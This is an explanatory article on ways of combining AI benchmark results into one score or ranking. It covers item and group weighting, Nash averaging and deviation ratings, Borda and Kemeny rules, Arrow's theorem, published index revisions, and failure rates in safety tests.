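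Group-weighting makes A's result less precise. Half of the result now depends on only 100 items, so its standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the item-weighted average (treating the items in each group as random draws). The result also depends on how the makers divide the items into groups. If they split the easy items into seven equal groups with the same success rates, there are eight groups in total and A leads again, by 81.3% to 80.6%.

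An evaluator who knows how the model will be used can avoid both defaults. If 70% of a company's real problems are easy and 30% are hard, the relevant averages are 69.0% for A and 74.5% for B.

### Families of similar tasks

Near-duplicates are a common reason for groups of unequal size. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has a suite of about 230 tasks, each of which is an item in the sense used here. They belong to about 80 families of between 1 and 20 somewhat similar tasks. METR gives each task a weight equal to the inverse square root of its family's size $F$:

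$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{F}} \qquad \text{so a whole family has weight} \qquad F \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{F}} = \sqrt{F}$$

A family of 20 tasks therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family with one task. It would count 20 times as much if every task had equal weight, and the same amount if every family had equal weight. METR uses these weights to fit a curve to success rates, but each family's share of the total weight is calculated the same way as for an average.

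The table illustrates the compromise with an invented suite whose families have 64, 4, 4 and 1 tasks. It shows the largest family's share of the total weight before and after that family grows to 100 tasks.

| Weight per task | Share with 64 tasks | Share with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every task | 88% | 92% |
| Inverse square root of family size | 62% | 67% |
| Equal for every family | 25% | 25% |

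If the 64 tasks were exact copies, they would carry no more information about a model's range than one task, and equal family weights would be right. If they had no more in common than tasks from different families, equal task weights would be right. Most families are somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the similarity within a family by a correlation $\rho$, and a family of $F$ tasks is then worth

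$$F_{\text{eff}} = \frac{F}{1+(F-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. This equals $\sqrt{F}$ when $\rho = 1/(\sqrt{F}+1)$, which is 0.33 for a family of 4 and 0.11 for a family of 64. The square root is therefore about right if large families are more varied than small ones.

For a fixed $\rho$, a family never counts for more than $1/\rho$ independent tasks, whereas $\sqrt{F}$ keeps increasing as the family grows. One family can therefore still dominate a suite under the square-root rule, but it needs many more tasks than under equal task weights. In the invented suite, the largest family would reach 90% of the weight at 81 tasks under equal task weights and at 2,025 under the square-root rule.

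The rule makes little difference to METR's results. Removing the weighting changes its time horizons (the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time) by less than 10%. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from overall success rates alone. Those estimates were usually within 25% of the originals, and METR thought the weighting probably explained most of the difference. Small effects are plausible for this suite because even a family of 20 tasks makes up less than 9% of it.

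### Clone invariance

A rule is clone invariant if adding an exact copy of an item, group or model leaves the result unchanged. Neither of the usual averages has this property, because copying an item or group doubles its influence relative to every other item or group.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how much a near-copy can distort results. Three models, here called X, Y and Z, are tested on three groups of items. The maintainers then add group 3b, a minor variant of group 3.

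| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Group 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86.0 | 77 | 83.8 |
| Model Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.0 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Model Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84.0 | 98 | 87.5 |

The new group reverses the whole ranking. If the evaluator treats groups 3 and 3b as one family with the weight of a single group, the original order returns, with X at 86.2, Y at 84.8 and Z at 83.8. The square-root rule puts X (85.0) back ahead of Y (84.8) but leaves Z first with 85.6.

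Both fixes require someone to notice that the two groups are near-duplicates. This is easy when one person wrote both, but much harder when a suite combines datasets from many sources and the two groups look different but test the same skill.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *Nash averaging*, which uses the Nash equilibrium from game theory to find the weights from the score matrix itself.

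The rule starts from an imaginary game between two players. The first chooses a model, or a mixture of models with probabilities $p$, and wants a high score. The second chooses a weight for each group, $q$, and wants the score to be low. If $S$ is the score matrix, the first player is solving

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\; p^{\top} S\, q$$

At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. For the original three groups in the table, the second player gives 69.7% of the weight to group 1, 30.3% to group 3 and nothing to group 2. With those weights, X and Z both average 85.06 and Y averages 85.00, so the first player has no reason to switch to Y. The first player's mixture is 60.6% X and 39.4% Z. It scores 85.06 on groups 1 and 3 and 85.5 on group 2, so the second player would gain nothing by moving weight to group 2.

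A model's Nash average is its weighted average under the second player's weights. X and Z therefore tie for first with 85.06, and Y is just behind. When a game has several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is always unique and spreads its probabilities most evenly.

Suppose the maintainers add an exact copy of group 3. The second player gains no new way to lower any model's score, because weight on the copy has the same effect as weight on the original. The total weight on the pair stays at 30.3%, which the maximum-entropy equilibrium splits equally, giving each group 15.15%. Every model's result stays the same.

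The same applies to copies of models. If three agents beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each has an equilibrium probability of 1/3. If one agent is copied, it and its copy split that 1/3, so each gets 1/6.

In this example the rule also handles the near-copy 3b correctly. The first player's mixture scores 85.3 on 3b, slightly more than on group 3, so the second player gives 3b no weight and the results don't change. But the guarantee covers only exact copies, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that slightly different scores can make an equilibrium change abruptly.

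Even for exact copies, the guarantee can fail when there are several equilibria. Suppose Y scores 86 on every group instead of 85. Y alone now guarantees the first player 86, and many sets of weights hold X and Z to 86 or less. The most even of these gives each group a third of the weight, so X and Y tie at 86 and Z has 84. If the maintainers then copy group 3, the entropy measure treats the copy as a separate option, and the most even equilibrium gives group 3 and its copy about 42% of the weight together. Y and Z now tie at 86 and X falls to 84.7, so the copy has reversed the order of X and Z.

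Balduzzi and colleagues state invariance to copying as a general theorem. Their proof shows that the old equilibria remain equilibria after copying, with the original's weight split between it and its copy. This is enough to prove invariance when there is only one equilibrium, but when there are several, copying can change which one has the highest entropy.

The paper's main demonstration uses 54 Atari video games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test for game-playing agents. The score matrix has 20 rows, including a human player, an agent that acts at random, and some algorithms that appear more than once because several papers had reported them. After Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled the scores on each game to between 0 and 1, the human tied for first place with four algorithms at 0.354. Five of the 54 games received all the weight, and two of them, Double Dunk and Centipede,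 together received about 60%.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" concluded that algorithms had not yet surpassed humans on Atari, and that reports that they had reflected a suite with too many games that suit current algorithms. The equilibrium used in the paper may not be the one with the highest entropy, but humans and the best algorithms would tie under any equilibrium's weights, because a model that belongs to one equilibrium mixture gets the top score under all of them.

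The conclusion about human performance is weaker because the weights are chosen to make the best available score as low as possible. The result therefore describes performance on an unusually unfavourable selection of games. An algorithm could beat the human on most of the 54 games and still only tie under these weights.

### Too few groups, and no way to mark importance

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) tested the rule on newer data and found more extreme cases. With eight agents on the 54 Atari games, only four games had any weight, and four agents tied for first. When they added a human and a random agent, four games again had all the weight, but only one of them, Breakout, was among the original four. Some of that change may come from the rescaling, since new agents can change the highest and lowest scores on a game.

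The result on AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, is harder to defend. GPT-4 came first in every environment except web shopping. Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight and household tasks the other 13.5%, and with these weights GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. A user would learn more from a plain average about which model was the better agent overall.

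The rule also requires scores that are comparable across groups. On the raw Atari scores, the second player would put all the weight on Skiing only because its units give every agent a score below −10,000.

Lanctot and colleagues also object to making clone invariance for tasks a goal. If the makers of a suite include a test twice because they want it to count double, a clone-invariant rule ignores the second copy. More generally, Nash averaging gives users no way to specify that one group matters more than another. Balduzzi and colleagues had noted that their rule takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights.

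The objection is strongest when a benchmark has a known purpose. A hospital that wants a model for writing discharge letters should give letters a large weight, even if every model writes them equally well. An evaluator can handle redundancy and importance separately by first merging near-copies into families and then choosing a weight for each family. This takes human judgement, but readers can see the weights and argue about them. Nash averaging seems more useful as a diagnostic, because it shows on which groups the leading models have different strengths.

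### Deviation ratings

The later *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps clone invariance but is designed for games with any number of players, including games where one player's gain is not another's loss. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in such games, and there may be many with no obvious way to choose among them.

They use a *coarse correlated equilibrium* instead. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known probability distribution $\sigma$. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. For a player with payoff $G$, the average gain from always choosing $a'$ is

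$$\delta(a') = \sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\bigl[\,G(a', a_{\text{others}}) - G(a)\,\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the combination that the mediator draws and $a_{\text{others}}$ is the other players' part of it. This gain is the *deviation rating* of $a'$. It is never above zero at an equilibrium, and a rating closer to zero is better.

To calculate the ratings, an evaluator finds the distribution that minimises the largest gain across all players and choices. The choices with this gain get it as their rating. The evaluator then fixes those values, minimises the largest gain among the remaining choices, and repeats this until every choice has a rating. Each step is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly.

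A copied model or group has the same gain as the original, so adding copies does not change the largest gain. Several distributions may produce the same ratings, but the procedure selects the gains and never has to choose among the distributions, which avoids the problem with entropy described above. In a two-player game like the one for X, Y and Z, which has a single equilibrium, the ratings are the Nash averages minus a constant. X and Z would get 0 and Y would get −0.06.

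In Nash averaging, the player who chooses the groups looks for ones on which the models do badly. Marris and colleagues also changed this player's goal, rewarding it for choosing groups that separate the models. In their test on LiveBench, a suite with 18 groups of prompts for language models, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a group. Each model player's payoff is its model's score on that group minus the other model's score, and the third player's payoff is the size of that difference.

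Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first on LiveBench data from August 2024. Each was strong in a different area. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. Marris and colleagues argue that such models should share a place unless someone assumes that some skills matter more than others.

That is a reasonable position for a general leaderboard, but it won't help a buyer who has to pick one of the four. The new game resolves the complaint about favouring the hardest groups, but not the one about importance, because a clone-invariant rule cannot count a repeated group twice.

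### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Editors set the weights in most published indexes by hand. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, combines several benchmarks into one score, and its editors revise both the benchmarks and the weights several times a year. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 61 on version 4.1.1, and it scored 53 on version 4.3 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The eight-point drop coincided with two revisions in quick succession.

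Version 4.1.1 was a small update, much smaller than the next two. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it on 6 August with new grader models and a newer release of τ³-Banking, which tests agents in a banking setting, and reported that scores rose slightly.

| Version | Benchmarks added | Benchmarks removed | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (4 September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | More weight on tests with held-out items. Agents 30%, coding 20%, general 30%, scientific reasoning 20% |
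| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Category weights unchanged. Share of benchmarks with private tasks or answers rises from 40% to 45% |

Several of these changes would lower almost any model's score. The editors removed GPQA Diamond because the best models were already close to the maximum score. One of the additions, GDP.pdf, consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis reports that the best score on it was 33.2%, by Astra. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has harder tasks than the version it replaced. Artificial Analysis lists the replacement of τ³-Banking by AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating business workflows, among the changes for version 4.3.

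When an editor moves a weight $w$ from a benchmark where a model scores $s$ to one where it scores $s'$, the index changes by $w(s'-s)$. For example, if 5% of the weight moved to GDP.pdf from a benchmark on which Astra scored 95%, Astra's index would drop by 3.1 points. Two or three such changes could account for the whole fall without any change in the model. An exact breakdown would require Astra's score on every old and new benchmark and the weights in both versions.

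The category weights stayed the same between versions 4.2 and 4.3, so they can't explain any change between the two. The private share rose from 40% to 45% because of the new private test set in AutomationBench-AA, which suggests that this benchmark has a weight of about 5%. If it took over the weight of τ³-Banking, that swap could have moved a model's index by at most 5 points.

The revisions probably also changed the order of the leading models. Claude Opus 5 was first on version 4.1.1 with 63, compared with a reported 61 for Astra. On version 4.3, Opus 5 scored 51 and Astra 53. On these figures, Opus 5 dropped 12 points and Astra dropped 8, although part of the difference could come from the reasoning effort Artificial Analysis used for each model.

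As with FrontierMath, scores from different versions are not directly comparable. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on version 4.1 with a score of 60. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, tied for first on version 4.3 with 53.

The index has since changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category now has 25% of the weight. In this design, adding items to a benchmark doesn't increase its influence, but moving it to another category or changing a category's weight can change its influence.

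The total depends on how the categories are weighted. In *aa intelligence index*, Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. If coding and science counted for 35% each and the other two categories for 15% each, the total would be 22.0. If those weights were swapped, it would be 30.1. Raschka warns that the published category scores may not reproduce the official total exactly, partly because Artificial Analysis freezes one benchmark's rating when it calculates the total and may later update the rating it displays. To compare models with similar totals, a reader therefore needs the exact inputs as well as the weights.

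## Combining rankings instead of scores

An average only makes sense if the scores are in comparable units, and many suites mix units. One group may report accuracy, another a judge's rating from 1 to 10, and a third the seconds a model took to answer. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six groups, where lower scores are better. On the third group, systems A, B and C score 10, 13 and 15. On the fourth, all three score between 0.01 and 0.03. When all the scores are added up, the large numbers in the third group put A first and C last, but without that group the order is reversed.

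Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 helps, but some metrics have no upper or lower limit, and a gain of 0.1 can still be harder to achieve in one group than in another. Rank-based rules avoid both problems by keeping only the order of the models in each group. In this example, adding up the ranks puts C first and A last.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose three models take five groups, with these results.

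| | Groups 1–3 | Groups 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

A model's *mean win rate* is the share of other models it matches or beats, averaged over the groups. A beats both rivals in three groups and neither in the other two, so its mean win rate is 0.6. B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.2.

The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model ranked below it in each group. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Without ties, the Borda count is the mean win rate multiplied by the number of groups and the number of other models (here 5 × 2), so the two produce the same ranking.

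Under *pairwise majority*, one model beats another if it ranks higher in more groups. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, whereas the Borda count puts B first. The results differ because A is last in groups 4 and 5, two places behind B. The Borda count includes the size of that gap, while pairwise majority counts only which model ranked higher.

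The *Kemeny consensus* is the ranking that disagrees least with the groups. For each possible ranking $\sigma$, the evaluator counts the pairs of models that each group puts in the opposite order, and picks the ranking with the smallest total:

$$\sigma^{*} = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d(\sigma_t, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the ranking from group $t$, and $d$ is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree. The order A, B, C has 4 disagreements and B, A, C has 5, so the Kemeny consensus agrees with the majority, as it always does when the majority comparisons form a consistent ranking without ties.

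If two suites have the same best ranking under Kemeny, that ranking also has the fewest disagreements on the merged suite. The main drawback of Kemeny is that finding the best ranking can take a lot of computation. Ten models already have over 3.6 million possible orders, and no known method is fast in every case. Colombo and colleagues recommend Kemeny in principle but use the Borda count as an approximation in their experiments. In theory, the Borda ranking can have up to five times the minimum number of disagreements.

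### Adding a group or a model

With a fixed set of models, a model's Borda total is the sum of its points from each group, so a new group changes model A's lead over model B by the number of places between them in that group. With $m$ models, this change is at most $m-1$, which also limits how much a developer can gain by training for a single group. Under pairwise majority, a new group adds one vote, however far apart the two models rank in it. Neither rule is clone invariant for groups, because a copied group counts twice.

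Ranks also ignore how close the scores are. If the best models score 98.2%, 98.1% and 98.0% on an easy group, the gaps may be pure luck, but the group counts as much as one where they score 80%, 50% and 20%.

Adding a model doesn't change the averages of existing models, but it can change their order under Borda. The gap between two models in a group is one point plus one for every model ranked between them, so a new model ranked between them widens it. In the five-group example, A leads B by 3 points to 2 without C, but B leads by 7 to 6 with C included. If a slightly weaker copy of A is then added, ranking just below A in every group, A gains a point in all five groups, while B gains one only in the two groups where it beats A. A now leads by 11 to 9. Each addition changes which of the two leads, although their order stays the same within every group. A stays ahead of B under pairwise majority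 throughout.

The rule for counting ties also matters, especially when models are ranked on individual pass-or-fail items, because it determines how much weight each item gets. Suppose $p$ models pass an item and $q$ fail it. If a tie counts as half a win, passing is worth $(p+q)/2$ more points than failing. This difference is the same for every item, so the ranking matches the one by total score. If only outright wins count, passing is worth $q$ more points, which gives hard items more weight. If ties count as full wins, passing is worth $p$ more points, which gives easy items more weight.

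### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating groups as voters and models as candidates. They show that no rank-based rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- *Non-dictatorship*: No single group determines the final ranking regardless of the others.
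- *Pareto efficiency*: If every group ranks A above B, the final ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: The final order of A and B depends only on how each group orders those two. Adding or removing C cannot reverse it.
- *Universality*: The rule works for every possible combination of group rankings, with at least three groups and any list of three or more models.

Every rule violates at least one condition. A leaderboard that copied the ranking from one group and ignored the rest would violate only non-dictatorship. Mean win rate, Borda and Kemeny all violate independence. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, but for some combinations of rankings it produces a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, which uses the size of the gaps as well as the order.

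Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure of independence with nine groups. They start with three models and then add a fourth.

| | Original order | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Groups 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Groups 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Their version of the win rate counts only outright wins and divides by the number of models, including the model itself. Models 1 and 2 start level on 10/27, with model 3 on 7/27. After the addition, model 2 leads with 19/36, ahead of model 1 with 16/36, model 4 with 10/36 and model 3 with 9/36. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1. The correct count is three wins in each of the first four groups and two in each of the last two, which makes 16, and model 2 leads either way.)

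Within each group, the order of the original three models did not change. The tie broke because model 2 beats model 4 in all nine groups, while model 1 beats it in only six.

Pairwise majority doesn't give a ranking here, because model 1 beats model 2 by 6 to 3, model 2 beats model 3 by 7 to 2, and model 3 beats model 1 by 5 to 4. Kemeny ranks them 1, 2, 3, with ten pairwise disagreements. It keeps that order when model 4 is added, but Arrow's theorem implies that the order can't always stay the same when a model is added.

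### Diversity and sensitivity

Arrow's theorem proves that reversals are possible but not how large they are in practice. To find out, Zhang and Hardt defined two measures. *Diversity* is the extent to which the groups disagree about the ranking of the models. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ groups and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of these sums over $m$ models, then

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

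Diversity is 0 when every group ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are random. For the original three models in the nine-group example, the rank sums are 17, 17 and 20, so diversity is 0.96.

*Sensitivity* is the largest change in the final ranking that someone could cause without changing the order of the existing models in any group. Zhang and Hardt report it as the share of model pairs that swap order, and as the largest move by any one model, on a scale where 1 is a move from top to bottom.

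They tested seven score-based suites by replacing some of the correct answers in each group with random ones. They also tested eleven rank-based suites, including three from HELM, Stanford University's suite for language models, and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. For these, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top fifth. Both searches are approximate, so the true maximum effect may be larger than the one they found.

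| Score-based suite | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 0.86 (85 places) |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 0.72 (62 places) |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.33 (9 places) |

More than half of the rank-based suites had a furthest move of at least 0.5. In one HEIM suite about the visual appeal of images, 40% of the pairs changed order. That suite had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models, and 40% of the pairs was only four out of ten. In a group of five, a furthest move of 0.5 is two places.

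Zhang and Hardt conclude that suites face a trade-off between diversity and stability, because the more diverse suites were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for the score-based suites and 0.61 for the rank-based ones. When sensitivity was measured by the furthest move instead, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. They also included artificial suites at the two extremes of diversity, one with 100 copies of the same group and one with random scores. If the correlations include these suites, they probably overstate how closely diversity and sensitivity are related in real ones.

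Some trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable. If every group ranks A above B, changing the weights or adding models cannot reverse their order under an average or a win rate. The order can reverse only if groups disagree, and diversity is a measure of that disagreement. A suite made of copies of one test would be perfectly stable, but it would contain no more information than that test.

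#### Is label noise irrelevant to an average?

Zhang and Hardt describe random answers as an irrelevant change because they leave the expected order of the models in the group the same. But an average also depends on the gaps between scores. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a group's answers stay correct and models score $p$ on the randomised rest, a score of $s$ becomes

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)p$$

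Every gap between two models shrinks to $\alpha$ times its original size. This has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the group's weight by $\alpha$.

In the algebra and geometry example from the first section, model A leads by 0.50 in algebra and model B leads by 0.75 in geometry, so B has the higher group-weighted average. If more than a third of the geometry answers become random, B's lead in geometry falls below 0.50 and A comes first overall. But a geometry test with that many random answers is a worse test, so it is reasonable for it to have less influence.

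The search also allowed extreme changes. It had to preserve only 1% of the answers in a group, or even fewer when the spread of scores differed greatly between groups, so one group could have 100 or more times the weight of another. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, OpenLLM's furthest move fell from 0.86 to 0.45 and the share of reversed pairs fell from 54% to 13%. These figures are best understood as a stress test of the weights, but they are still a useful warning because real suites contain faulty answers that reduce a group's influence without anyone intending it.

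Adding a model comes closer to an irrelevant change, since it adds no information about A's or B's own performance. A defender of Borda could reply that if many models rank between A and B in a group, the gap there is probably large, so the extra models are informative. This is a good argument when only rankings exist, as in an election. But benchmark designers usually have the scores and can measure the gap directly, regardless of which other models were submitted.

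### Dropping groups

Colombo and colleagues tested how much rankings change when fewer groups are used. They used 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME. For each subset size, they drew 100 random sets of groups, ranked the systems on each set, and compared the result with the ranking from the full suite. They did this separately for the Borda count and the average.

Borda rankings stayed closer to their full-suite version than average rankings did, especially when between a quarter and three quarters of the groups were included. This makes sense because adding or removing a group with unusually large score gaps can change an average a lot, but can move a system only a limited number of places in a Borda count. The comparison measures stability, not accuracy, because each rule was compared with its own full-suite result. The set of systems also stayed fixed, so the comparison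 didn't test Borda's main weakness, which is that adding or removing a system can change the order of the others.

On the full suites, the two rules produced similar rankings. The same system came first under both rules on each of the three suites, and the rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 (where 1 means identical order). Lower positions sometimes differed. On XTREME, the third-best system by average was sixth by Borda.

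Colombo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 systems and 20 groups in which they reversed the true order of the systems on some of the groups. The average got more than three quarters of the pairs wrong after 2, 3 or 5 reversals, depending on the setting. A two-level Borda count, which ranks systems within each group and then across groups, took 10 or 11 reversals to do as badly. The simulation exaggerates the Borda count's advantage because, in all but the most extreme setting, the reversed groups had wider gaps between systems than the normal groups, which gave them extra weight in the average. With equal gaps, about half of the groups would have to be reversed to overturn the average's ranking too.

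Their experiments with individual items gave stranger results. These experiments compared the average, the two-level Borda count, and a one-level count that pools the rankings from all items. On eight of nine datasets of text-generation results, the three rules produced three different winners. The two Borda versions had correlations between −0.08 and 0.28, which is surprisingly low for rules that start from the same item rankings. These figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

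### Dropping a model from HELM

HELM originally ranked language models by mean win rate over 16 core groups, called scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 37 models. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a much weaker model.

Perlitz and colleagues argue that such swaps should be expected. Companies often release a model in several sizes, and the smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse on everything. As with the copy of A in the five-group example, the largest version beats the smaller ones in nearly every group, while competing models beat them only in some. A company could exploit this by submitting many slightly weakened copies of its own model.

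Perlitz and colleagues also tested how HELM's grouping of datasets affects its rankings. HELM has 16 scenarios containing 40 datasets, and it averages the datasets within each scenario before comparing models. They repeatedly drew new sets of groups from the existing ones and checked whether neighbouring models at the top swapped places. The swap rate was 22% when each scenario was a group and 14% when each dataset was. Part of the improvement presumably comes from having 40 groups instead of 16. Treating datasets separately also changes the weights, since a scenario with several datasets then counts several times.

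Their third complaint was that a win rate doesn't measure how good a model is at any task. A model with a mean win rate of 0.9 might solve 95% of the items, or it might solve 20% when its rivals solve 10%.

HELM's developers switched from mean win rate to mean score in 2025 because a model's win rate, unlike its mean score, can change when other models join or leave the comparison. To average the scores, they rescaled those that were not already between 0 and 1.

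This solved the problem of irrelevant models but brought back the problem of units. For example, converting a rating $r$ on a scale from 1 to 10 with $(r-1)/9$ makes one rating point worth as much as 11 percentage points of accuracy. If all serious models get ratings between 7 and 8.5, while their accuracy in mathematics ranges from 20% to 80%, the ratings can separate two models by at most 0.17 and the mathematics scores by up to 0.60, so mathematics has far more influence on the ranking. Under mean win rate, both would have had the same range of influence. The average is still the better choice for a leaderboard that adds models every month, because the maintainers can publish and adjust the scaling but can't control which models exist.

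HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, so it seems unlikely to change its rule again. The text-embedding benchmark MTEB moved in the opposite direction. Zhang and Hardt classed it as score-based in 2024, and it has since adopted the Borda count.

### When pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue that real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. They recommend pairwise majority, because adding a new model doesn't change how it ranks any two existing models against each other, and they look for conditions under which it never produces a cycle.

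Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters, whereas Zhang and Hardt used groups. HELM's version of MMLU records several metrics for each of 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of these metrics produce a cycle: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

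They found a similar problem with Borda. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison.

Any one of three conditions is enough to rule out cycles. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- *Single-peakedness*: Someone can arrange the models along a line so that each metric has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
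- *Group separability*: Any set of three or more models splits into two parts such that every metric puts one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
- *Near-consensus*: Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

With three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. In the earlier five-group example, B is never last, and pairwise majority gives a ranking without cycles. In the nine-group example, each model comes last in at least one group, and pairwise majority produces a cycle.

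Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations, pairing each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of metrics. At least one condition held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the combinations. Single-peakedness was the most common, at 40.9%. The conditions are stricter than necessary for a consistent ranking. Pairwise majority gave one in 93.7% of the individual cases (one combination on one subject), compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

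These figures somewhat overstate how much the metrics agree. Four of the six metrics are variants of checking whether the answer matches the correct one, so they tend to agree. Single-peakedness held on all subjects for 99% of the combinations made up only of these four, but for just 33% of those that included speed or length. The main results also break ties alphabetically, which makes metrics agree on the order of tied models even though that order is arbitrary. With random tie-breaking, the 40.9% for single-peakedness falls to 30.3%.

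The results for three distinct metrics are more informative. The table also includes two suites for conventional classification algorithms, PMLB (six algorithms) and OpenML (seven). In HELM MMLU, a case is one set of models on one subject, and the metrics are accuracy, speed and length. In PMLB and OpenML, a case is one dataset.

| Suite | Cases | At least one condition holds | Consistent majority ranking | One model beats all others |
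|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The last column is encouraging for someone who only needs to choose a model. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest set of models that each beat every model outside the set, then choosing among them by the metric that matters most for the application. On OpenML, this set was smaller than the full list of models for 18 of the 19 datasets without an overall winner.

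Single-peakedness is less likely to hold on large leaderboards, because adding a model or a metric can break it, while removing one never does. With three metrics, the condition held in 92.6% of cases with three models but in only 22.6% with nine. The rate for nine models is still far above the 0.004% expected from random rankings, so the metrics share a lot of structure. But HELM's leaderboard for MMLU had 23 models, and many leaderboards have over a hundred.

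The guarantee also covers only the step from metrics to a ranking within one subject. Gordienko and colleagues combine the 57 subject rankings into an overall result with a second rule, which resembles a median for rankings. That rule takes rankings as its input, so Arrow's theorem applies again unless the subject rankings are restricted in some way. Their experiments don't test how often the conditions hold when the subjects are the voters, which is the case that matters most for a leaderboard that combines many groups.

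## Counting failures in safety tests

Safety tests mostly count what a model does wrong. An evaluator sends the model requests that it should refuse, or gives an agent a job in which it could do damage, and records every unsafe outcome. The *failure count* is the number of these outcomes, and the *failure rate* is that number divided by the number of items tested. A longer test gives the model more chances to fail, so its failure count can rise with the number of items, just as its total score can on a capability benchmark.

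Suppose a model fails on 20 of 200 hazardous prompts, a rate of 10%. If the maintainers then add 1,800 prompts on which it never fails, the rate drops to 1%. The model still fails on the same 20 prompts, and anyone who could get a harmful answer before can still get one. Adding prompts never lowers the number of failures, but it lowers the failure rate whenever the model fails less often on the new prompts than on the old ones.

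Suppose a model fails on 20 of 200 hazardous prompts and on none of 1,800 others. Its failure rate is 10% on hazardous prompts and 1% overall. If the 2,000 prompts are a fair sample of what users send, the overall rate is the right one for a forecast, and a service that receives a million such requests should expect about 10,000 failures. The 10% rate is the right one for describing how the model handles hazardous requests. The number of failures alone isn't enough for either purpose, because 20 failures could come from 200 prompts or from 200,000. Reporting the number of failures and prompts for each group lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

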